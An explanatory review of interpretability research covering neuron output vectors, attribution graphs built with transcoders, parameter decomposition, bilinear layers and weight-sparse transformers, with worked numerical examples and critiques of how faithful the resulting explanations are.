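Most descriptions of neurons start from the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

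Their main example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when a prompt asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs cover two unrelated subjects, hacking and the New Testament, but its effect on the output is the same for both. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

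Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that much of the confusion came from looking only at inputs. But the figure counts cases rather than neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons contribute only one concept. For example, a gated neuron can promote one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, without ever contributing both at once.

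A neuron's output is also only half of what it does. In the Python version of the small neuron from earlier, one line calculates when and how strongly the neuron fires, and the others give its effect. "Adds John" describes only the effect. To predict when the model will say "John", a reader also needs to know when the neuron fires, and the "John" neuron appears to fire in several quite different situations.

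Shone and Dunlap also tried moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a label worked out in one layer should still make sense in another. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A description based on neurons could therefore be readable at each step and still be very long. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

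### How many neurons matter at once?

Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to read in one respect, because they learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a reader would have to deal with in 23 open models, which have between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measures the share of its neurons each model has to keep for each token so that loss rises by no more than 2.9%, the same limit as in the Goodfire result.

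In all four families of dense models (ordinary models without experts), the share falls as the models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons in the model grows much faster than the share falls, so the number needed for each token rises:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
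| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

If every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, a person reading one label every five seconds would need about ten 40-hour weeks to read the labels that matter for a single token.

Part of the rise is due to depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number of neurons needed in each layer rises only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The limit is also stricter for larger models because they start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise in loss allows them less additional error. Both points make the trend less dramatic, but they don't reduce the number of neurons to be read in the largest model.

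The study also makes the original Goodfire result look less sparse. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but the shared expert was also running. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai puts the share of neurons that stayed on at about 18%. If Tigges and colleagues had ranked all the active neurons together, 12% would have been enough, which is still sparser than any of the Gemma models.

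Some of the apparent specialisation of neurons in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. If a router sends an expert only tokens from computer code, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The router may matter less there, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives.

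Despite its title, the study doesn't refute Cammarata's main claim that each neuron usually has one main function, because a model could have a million such neurons and still use a quarter of them on every token. The measurements so far are about length, a separate requirement for source code that single-function neurons don't satisfy by themselves. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure directly in a later labelling study.

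### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

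Cammarata thinks that little depends on where the threshold is, and that why things share a neuron matters much more. He would treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. He is probably right if the goal is to understand how networks learn, because researchers can study mixtures that follow a logic but would find nothing in accidental ones. The threshold matters more for predicting what a model will do. A reader who knows only that a neuron is "about the Titanic" will be surprised when it fires because the next word is "boat".

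Other critics worry about standards of evidence. *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical song by Chris Potts of Stanford that predates the essay, mocks sparse autoencoder research for ignoring outside evaluations and for scaling back its claims under new names. Research on neurons could easily develop the same problems. The early sparse autoencoder papers also had striking examples and good scores from automated judges, and the disappointing comparisons with simple methods came later. The neuron work has started with better tests, particularly simulation, but the essay has not been peer reviewed, and most of the supporting evidence comes from one company that sells interpretability.

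Even if nearly every neuron had one meaning, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which Nanda notes that superposition among neurons implies polysemantic neurons, so if nearly all neurons have one meaning, there can't be much superposition among them. But the residual stream in Qwen3-32B has 5,120 entries, and each layer has five times as many neurons writing to it, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Later layers have to cope with this overlap.

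IBTimes UK reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, responded with a sceptical parable. thezvi interprets his reaction as a sign that Yudkowsky slightly lowered his estimate of the danger. thezvi takes a middle view that the work is an important update about how networks form and operate, but doesn't mean that interpretability is nearly solved, much less that researchers will soon know how to make AI systems safe.

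The most serious objection is that even a perfect label for every neuron would leave out what the neurons do together. Nanda, for example, worries about a harmful plan that involves two harmless-looking neurons. Even if each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to label, as Cammarata hopes, a reader would still need to know how the neurons combine. Two neighbouring layers of Qwen3-32B contain about 655 million pairs of neurons, and the labels don't show how strongly any pair is connected.

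## Can the connections between the parts be read from the weights?

Even a perfectly labelled list of a network's parts would lack the statements that make up a program, such as "raise this score if both of these are present". To write such statements, researchers need to know how each part affects the others on every input, not only on the texts they examined.

For neurons, simple arithmetic on the weights gives part of the answer. The small neuron from earlier adds its activation times (0, 4, −2) to the residual stream. Suppose a neuron in a later layer has the input weights (1, 0.5, −1). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. Leaving rescaling aside, each unit of the first neuron's activation raises the second neuron's sum by 4. Researchers call this number a virtual weight because it isn't in the file but is calculated from weights that are.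 They can calculate virtual weights between learned features in the same way.

Many virtual weights in a real model are misleading. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they started with an easier question, how the parts interact on one particular prompt, mainly to avoid this problem.

### Tracing a single prompt

The method comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features drove which others on the way to one output token. The steps are:

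1. Train transcoders to stand in for the MLP layers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Its features therefore do the neurons' work, and researchers can connect one feature to the next without having to analyze the neurons in between.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head attended to each token, and treat those shares as constants. Do the same for the rescaling steps.
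3. Wherever a transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, add the difference back as an error term. The patched-up model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate the connections. With everything else held constant, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1.5.
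5. Remove whatever has little influence on the output. Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Group similar features by hand, then change them in the original model to check whether the graph predicted the effects.

Anthropic's transcoders are "cross-layer", which means that a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

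```
a[l] = JumpReLU(W_enc[l] · x[l])
y[l] ≈ sum over k ≤ l of W_dec[k→l] · a[k]
```

Here x[l] is the residual stream at layer l, y[l] is the real MLP output, and JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. One feature can replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers, which shortens the graphs.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, completes "calc: 36+59=". They used a transcoder with 30 million features. The graph shows several calculations running in parallel. One path handles only the last digits. A feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Less precise paths estimate the size of the answer, and one of their features represents a sum of about 92. Together, these paths lead to 95, the number near 92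 that ends in 5.

The last-digit feature works like an entry in a lookup table. The network needs such entries because a single feature can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up separate contributions from each number and fires if the total is high enough. If it fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because together they use the same four contributions. The network therefore has to recognise particular combinations first.

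To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features in the original model. Reversing the low-precision features disturbed the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path. When they reversed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91 rather than the expected 92. These tests support the separation into paths well, but the explanation of the 98 may fit partly by luck.

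Tests on addition also showed how unreliable the labels can be. Most subjects can't be checked completely, but there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could run them all and see exactly when each feature fired. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given based on ordinary text examples. For instance, they had taken the feature for 6 and 9 to represent any sum ending in 5.

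A second example involves two steps of recall. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although it also had a shortcut that bypassed it.

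### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The estimate is their impression rather than a measurement, but they had reason to hope for a higher number.

A harder test is to remove the error terms, let attention run normally, and see whether the transcoder can replace the MLP layers. With the largest transcoder in place, an 18-layer research model made the same top prediction as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the rate on all text might be higher. Even so, 50% is far too low for the transcoder to count as a runnable description of the model.

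Error terms also tend to be largest on unusual text. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Using the model's own neurons would avoid error terms, and Tigges and colleagues traced their small circuits between neurons. But in Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons, transcoders beat neurons on every measure.

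Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the model attends to particular tokens. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". The model attended there because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt", but the graph leaves this out. This is the induction mechanism that Huang and colleagues recovered in full from a small transformer. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter next to the right answer, but not how it identified that answer.

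Researchers could in principle extend this analysis to attention. A head computes its attention score from one token to another by multiplying values from the two tokens' streams, so researchers can divide the score among pairs of features, one from each token. But with 235 features active on each token, the average for Haiku's transcoder, there are up to 55,000 feature pairs for each head and each pair of tokens. Several heads may also perform a function together, in which case no single head's pairs would reveal it.

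Finally, a transcoder can match the model's activations and still compute them differently. The evidence is mixed. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured by ablating features. When the researchers made the same change in the model and in its patched-up copy, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, so the graphs are more reliable for nearby effects than for distant ones.

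Researchers outside Anthropic can also make these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool on PyPI that works for any model with ready-made transcoders. But better tools won't turn a graph for one prompt into source code, because the graph, like a debugger's record of a single run, shows only the branch the program took. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for declining to answer. A graph normally shows only active features, so a reader might never learn that the suppressed ones exist.

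### Connections that mean nothing

Researchers who want general rules have to go back to the virtual weights, which don't depend on the prompt. But features overlap in the residual stream, so almost every feature has some connection to every other, a problem called interference. Most of these overlaps are tiny, but a feature that shares 1,000 dimensions with a million others would have a cosine of about 0.15 with at least one of them by chance alone. A list of a feature's strongest connections could therefore consist mostly of coincidences.

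Ameisen and colleagues saw this in their 18-layer model. Many of the largest virtual weights from a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear relation to games. The list made much more sense after they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features fire together. But that measure comes from running the model on text, so the result was no longer a reading of the weights alone. The method also misses some real connections. If one feature always stops another from firing, the two never fire together, so the multiplication removes the connection between them.

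Connections are easier to read when the analysis is limited to one subject. When the researchers kept only the features that fired on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, most connections between them were interpretable. The resulting diagram covers two-digit addition in general, not just 36 + 59. Nobody has shown how to divide everything a language model does into subjects this well defined.

Misleading connections could in theory have been a flaw of the transcoders. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from Anthropic, gives the clearest evidence that they belong to the model itself. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer that correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", with "E". The connections that are by far the simplest to read lead straight from an input token to the predictions, with no transcoder involved. The largest of these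 from "IN" makes "utions" more likely, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because other connections outweigh this one.

The researchers then measured each connection's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much worse the loss becomes without it. The connection to "utions" is large but has little effect, and that effect is harmful. Helpful and harmful connections turned up at every size, so size alone can't separate them. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful.

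Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. This is encouraging, but writing out every virtual weight had expanded the model from 2.9 million numbers to about 331 million, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million numbers, 17 times as many as in the original. Some of those may be easier to read than the original weights. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would need fewer connections.

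### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals, rather than building a substitute for the model. The first versions, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025 and worked mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied a successor, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), to a complete small language model.

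Each piece of a matrix W reads one direction v from its input and writes one direction u to its output:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Δ is a remainder, which training keeps small. Many different splits satisfy this equation. Suppose W doubles its first input and triples its second. One split has a piece for each input. Another has a piece that reads the sum of the inputs and a piece that reads their difference:

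```
[2 0]   [2 0]   [0 0]   [1    1  ]   [ 1   -1  ]
[0 3] = [0 0] + [0 3] = [1.5  1.5] + [-1.5  1.5]
```

If usually only one of the inputs is nonzero, the first split is better because each input needs only one piece. With the second split, it needs both. Parameter decomposition uses this idea to choose between splits, and it asks for four things:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible matter for any given input.
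- The pieces that don't matter can be switched off, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

A helper network estimates each piece's importance g on each token, from 0 to 1. The training program then multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1, so it leaves essential pieces alone and can set unimportant ones to anything from fully off to fully on. In simplified form, it minimizes

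D(original output, output with the pieces scaled by m) + λ₁ Σ gᵖ + λ₂ F + λ₃‖Δ‖²

D measures how far the predictions have moved, p is a positive constant, and F penalizes pieces that matter on many tokens, which makes training less likely to merge unrelated jobs. The program picks some values of m at random. For others, it searches for the combination that does the most damage, and this search is the main innovation in VPD.

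The words "in any combination" matter because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, switching off both changes nothing. A method that only tested switching them off together would classify both as irrelevant, while VPD has to classify both as important.

Braun and colleagues split up a model with four layers and 67 million weights. They allowed 38,912 pieces for its 24 matrices, not counting the embedding, and training used about 10,000 of them. An average token needed 205. Allowing more pieces did not increase the number in use, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting their features. This considerably strengthens the hope that the pieces are the model's real parts.

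The decomposition is far from exact, though. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition also fails under a longer search for a damaging combination. After 20 steps, the predictions had shifted noticeably, and after 160 they bore no useful relation to the original ones. Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack, but they haven't established how much it should survive.

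### Six pieces or 150?

One of their examples shows why a short explanation can be wrong even when it gives the right answer. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. The researchers first looked for the fewest pieces that could produce this prediction and found six, in two easily understood pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other recognises the verb "lost" and prepares for a pronoun. They then repeated the search with the extra requirement that the result should survive damaging combinations of the other pieces. This time they needed 150:

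| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the others off | With the others partly on, at random | With the others partly on, in a damaging combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89.5% | 96.9% | Under 0.05% |
| 150 | 100% | 99.9% | 44.3% |

The six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is a warning sign. They can't suppress the model's other pathways, which would predict other words. The six-piece version is readable and seems to pass the usual test, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the rest of the model doesn't matter. Braun and colleagues don't claim to understand all 150 pieces, and even those fall short of a full account. If explaining one pronoun in a tiny model takes more than 150 pieces, a complete program for a large model would be very long.

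The results on attention are more encouraging. Because a piece can span several heads, VPD can find functions that heads share. One pair of pieces in the second layer makes several heads attend to the previous token, and removing one of the pair greatly reduces this. Another pair links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it", but sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Frozen attention leaves out this kind of explanation, though these results are only for a small model.

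The researchers also used a piece to make the edit mentioned earlier, which needed no further training. The piece is active at the start of emoticons, and they changed what it writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and disturbed other text less. With only ten examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. Braun and colleagues say they picked a favourable case.

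### The largest decompositions so far

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to larger models. They trained the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from, rather than judging them by their effect on the model's final predictions. Each piece also switches on and off together with a feature of the model's activations, so it has a meaning from the start. They tested one matrix from each of three language models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion weights.

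In one test, a language model acting as judge saw five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On Qwen-3-8B, the judge succeeded 57% of the time with the new method's pieces and 22% with VPD's. Removing the new method's pieces tied to a chosen feature was also 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. The comparison comes from the new method's developers, so VPD might do better if tuned by people who know it well. Still, it is a serious warning that VPD's success on four layers may not carry over to larger models.

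The new method achieves this by giving up some advantages of parameter decomposition. Cao and colleagues dropped the losses that make the pieces add up to the original weights and that let researchers switch off unimportant pieces separately, because these losses had mixed or negative effects in their tests. They also show that an ordinary transcoder is a special case of their approach. The resulting pieces may be more readable, but there is less reason to think they are the model's own parts.

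One matrix is also a very small part of Qwen-3-8B, which has about 250 in its layers. The largest model whose layers the researchers completely split into pieces is GPT-2 small, with 72 matrices and 442,368 pieces. They checked the method against a known circuit in that model. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to detect that "John" appears twice and answer "Mary". The method found pieces for the known steps, and removing one pair of pieces from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that keeps the model from repeating "John". Some pieces were broader than the known mechanism, and the researchers only partly understood several others.

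### Layers that need no test inputs

All these methods run the model on a great deal of text, because the nonlinear function in an ordinary neuron makes its behaviour hard to summarise in advance. A bilinear MLP avoids this. It is one of the gated designs in Shazeer's 2020 paper, and it simply leaves out the Swish function of a SwiGLU neuron. The activation is then (x·g) × (x·u). With the earlier weights g = (1, −1, 3) and u = (−1, 0, 1), it is

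(x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃)(−x₁ + x₃) = −x₁² + 3x₃² + x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ − x₂x₃

This formula holds for every input. The term x₁x₂, for instance, shows that the first two entries raise the activation when they have the same sign. Multiplying each neuron's formula by that neuron's effect on the score of a word such as "while", then adding the results across the layer, gives a single formula of the same kind for that word. If the residual stream has 768 entries, this formula has 295,296 coefficients, however many neurons the layer has.

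That is too many to read, but standard algebra can rewrite any such formula as a sum of squares, each multiplied by a positive or negative number. For example, x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Each square depends on only one direction in the stream. If a few squares have much larger multipliers than the rest, their directions give a good short description of how the layer affects the word, and we can find them without running the model.

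This makes a single layer easier to analyze, but not a whole transformer. A second bilinear layer multiplies the first one's products together, so its formula involves up to four entries at a time, and the number of terms rises steeply with each further layer. Attention still uses softmax, which has no such formula. The coefficients also include combinations of features that never occur together in real text, so interference remains a problem. Most current models use SwiGLU, so a developer who wants this readability has to choose bilinear layers before training.

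## Can a network be trained so that its weights are readable?

The methods so far try to interpret a network after it has been trained. Researchers can instead change the training so that the network is easier to interpret. Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer allow only parts that convert directly into code, and bilinear layers leave out a function that is hard to analyze.

In an earlier attempt, from 2022, researchers at Anthropic changed how neurons respond by introducing the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's sum by its softmax share within the layer. For two neurons with sums of 4 and 1, the shares are about 0.95 and 0.05, so the activations are 3.8 and 0.05. This makes it harder for a network to spread a concept thinly over many neurons. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim,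 2026), more of the neurons then responded to just one concept each, and the model predicted text about as well as before. But each neuron still had just as many connections.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and forced most of their weights to be exactly zero, which removed the corresponding connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

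After each training step, the program keeps a set number of the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and changes the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two: (0.80, −0.02, 0, 0). If the next step changes them to (0.79, −0.01, 0.015, 0), the third weight is now larger in size than the second, so the result is (0.79, 0, 0.015, 0). A connection that training has removed can therefore come back. Training starts with no limit on how many weights are kept, then gradually lowers the number, usually over the first half of the run.

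The limit on nonzero weights discourages spreading a concept out. A neuron needs 50 nonzero weights to read all of a concept that occupies 50 entries of the residual stream, but only one if the concept has its own entry. The limit also makes the individual entries, which the researchers call channels, more likely to mean something, because rotating the residual stream, which is harmless in an ordinary transformer, would turn most of the zeros into other numbers and break the limit.

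To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. In one task, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single channels that a layer reads or writes, and single entries of the vectors that attention heads use. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

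The search gives every node a switch that, when off, freezes the node's activation at its average over the training text. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, not the model's weights, to reduce the model's loss on the task plus a penalty for every node left on. The target is a task loss of 0.15, at which the right answer typically gets a probability of about 86%.

The researchers ran the same search on a dense model, which was trained without the limit and predicted Python equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense model's. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

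### Nine weights that close a string

A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine edges. An attention head in it compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token so far, attends most where they match best, and copies a "value" from there. Here is the circuit in code, with 1 or −1 in place of each real weight and without offsets or rescaling:

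```
# first MLP layer, at every token
single = max(0, x[205])       # neuron 2790
double = max(0, x[207])       # neuron 863
x[985] += double + single     # is this an opening quote?
x[460] += double - single     # which kind?

# a later attention head, at the last token
share  = softmax(6 * x[985])  # over all tokens so far
x[83] += sum(share * x[460])
```

The embedding marks an opening single quote in channel 205 and an opening double quote in channel 207. Two weights carry these marks to the two neurons. Four more connect both neurons to both channel 985 and channel 460. The seventh weight turns channel 985 into the attention head's key, the eighth turns channel 460 into its value, and the ninth writes the result to channel 83, which determines whether the closing quote is single or double.

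If the unfinished line `print("Circuit sparsity` has four tokens, and the second is the bracket with its double quote, channels 985 and 460 are both 1 at that token and 0 at the other three. The head gives that token a share of its attention equal to e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + 3), or 0.99, so channel 83 gets 0.99 and the model closes the string with a double quote. With a single quote, channel 83 would get −0.99. If there were 200 other tokens, the share would fall to 0.67, but channel 83 would still have the right sign.

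The 6 in the code stands for the query, which could depend on the current token. Gao and colleagues tested whether it does by fixing it at one value for all text. The loss rose by only 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query, so treating it as a constant is a reasonable simplification.

This is about as close to source code as anyone has come in a trained language model, but it covers only one task. The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers found that some of the nodes, but not all, keep exactly the same meaning on other text.

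### Predicting a mistake from the circuit

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

A reader of this circuit can predict how it will fail. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among ten, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. The whole model, with nothing switched off, did close nested lists with a single bracket once they were long enough. As the circuit also implied, an extra bracket in a comment before a flat list made the model close the list twice. The bracket-checking transformer that Huang and colleagues decompiled avoided this problem with its start-of-text marker.

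The long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability. The trick's success is stronger evidence than circuit size, because the researchers used the explanation to predict new behaviour and then observed it in the full model.

They interpreted only three circuits by hand, though, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day. They describe the bracket circuit as having seven nodes and four edges, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. They also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 connections. They only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of the company's sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes that randomly chosen neurons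 and connections are generally much less readable than those in the published circuits.

### The price of readability

For a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. A wider network has more possible places to put each connection, and fewer connections per neuron.

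That is encouraging, since it means there isn't always a trade-off between readability and ability. But the models in this comparison had only 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year later, still describes this as a challenge. Training for longer didn't solve the problem, because it improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

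The larger drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If a dense model costs $1 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

Most of the zeros save no computing time, because AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and the scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. The H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its block-multiplying units but only about 60 trillion elsewhere. Training also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to work out an update for every weight, including those at zero, to find out which zeros should become nonzero again. The researchers think better software would help considerably. They still don't expect this kind of sparsity to match the efficiency of dense models, because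 even a chip designed for it would need extra space for wiring to send each weight to the right place.

### Are the circuits faithful?

The search rewards small circuits that get the right answer, but the full model may not use those circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this by training sparse models on simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on a third task, about question marks.

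The circuits themselves did less well. In one test, Drori took a task in which the model had to continue with "he" after a man's name and "she" after a woman's, and made it nonsensical by replacing those words with "is" and "when". The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the original task. The search had evidently built a circuit from available parts rather than finding one that the model uses.

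Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. The sentences used in the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by looking only at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. That shortcut always fails with two men or two women. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with same-sex pairs, so it can't have relied on the shortcut alone, but many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that was almost always wrong on them.

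Rescaling explains part of this. Suppose 20 nodes each raise the right answer's score a little. Keeping only two of them leaves a tenth of the increase, but it also shrinks the rest of the residual stream, so the model's final rescaling step magnifies what is left. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, but they generalised better in only one of the two models tested.

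These results apply only partly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits. Averages might have been more faithful, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Gao and colleagues also say their circuits fail stricter tests, such as replacing the supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other text. A reply to Drori's post recommends switching off random or deliberately damaging combinations of nodes. Under the same kind of test, the "princess" explanation grew from six pieces to 150.

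*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports small circuits in another language model. One makes "eat" more likely when a hungry character goes looking for something to do. Setting its hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and "spin" more likely, which is good evidence of what the neuron does. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's behaviour, and the median was 12. But these circuit sizes come from another search for sufficient parts, so the same doubt applies to them.

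### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied when individual nonzero weights in the MLP layers matter, without choosing any tasks. They set a weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python test to identify such tokens, for example "the current token is `import` or `from`". Next, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the test was true. If the test is good, this should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and switching the weight on everywhere else instead should recover at most 25%.

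On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, as did 9.6% of those in Drori's. In two dense models, the rates were 1.5% (same design as Drori's) and 0.4% (Pythia-70m).

These rates understate the difference in how much remains unexplained, because about 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero and need no explanation. If the rates held throughout both models, about 180 of every 10,000 weights would remain unexplained in the sparse model and 9,850 in the dense one.

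Still, most of the nonzero weights failed. Some may have a simple role that the tests can't capture, because the tests use only nearby tokens and not properties such as whether a word refers to a person. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the test used only the current token and 0.83 when it used tokens up to eight positions back. Even when a weight passes, the test shows only when the weight matters, and a programmer would also want to know what it does at those times.

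### Bridges to an ordinary model

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model and connected them with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back.

Even with accurate translation, the two models could still compute the next layer differently. Training therefore also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and it penalizes any difference between their predictions and the dense model's. Each hybrid crosses only once, because with many layers there are too many possible combinations to train them all.

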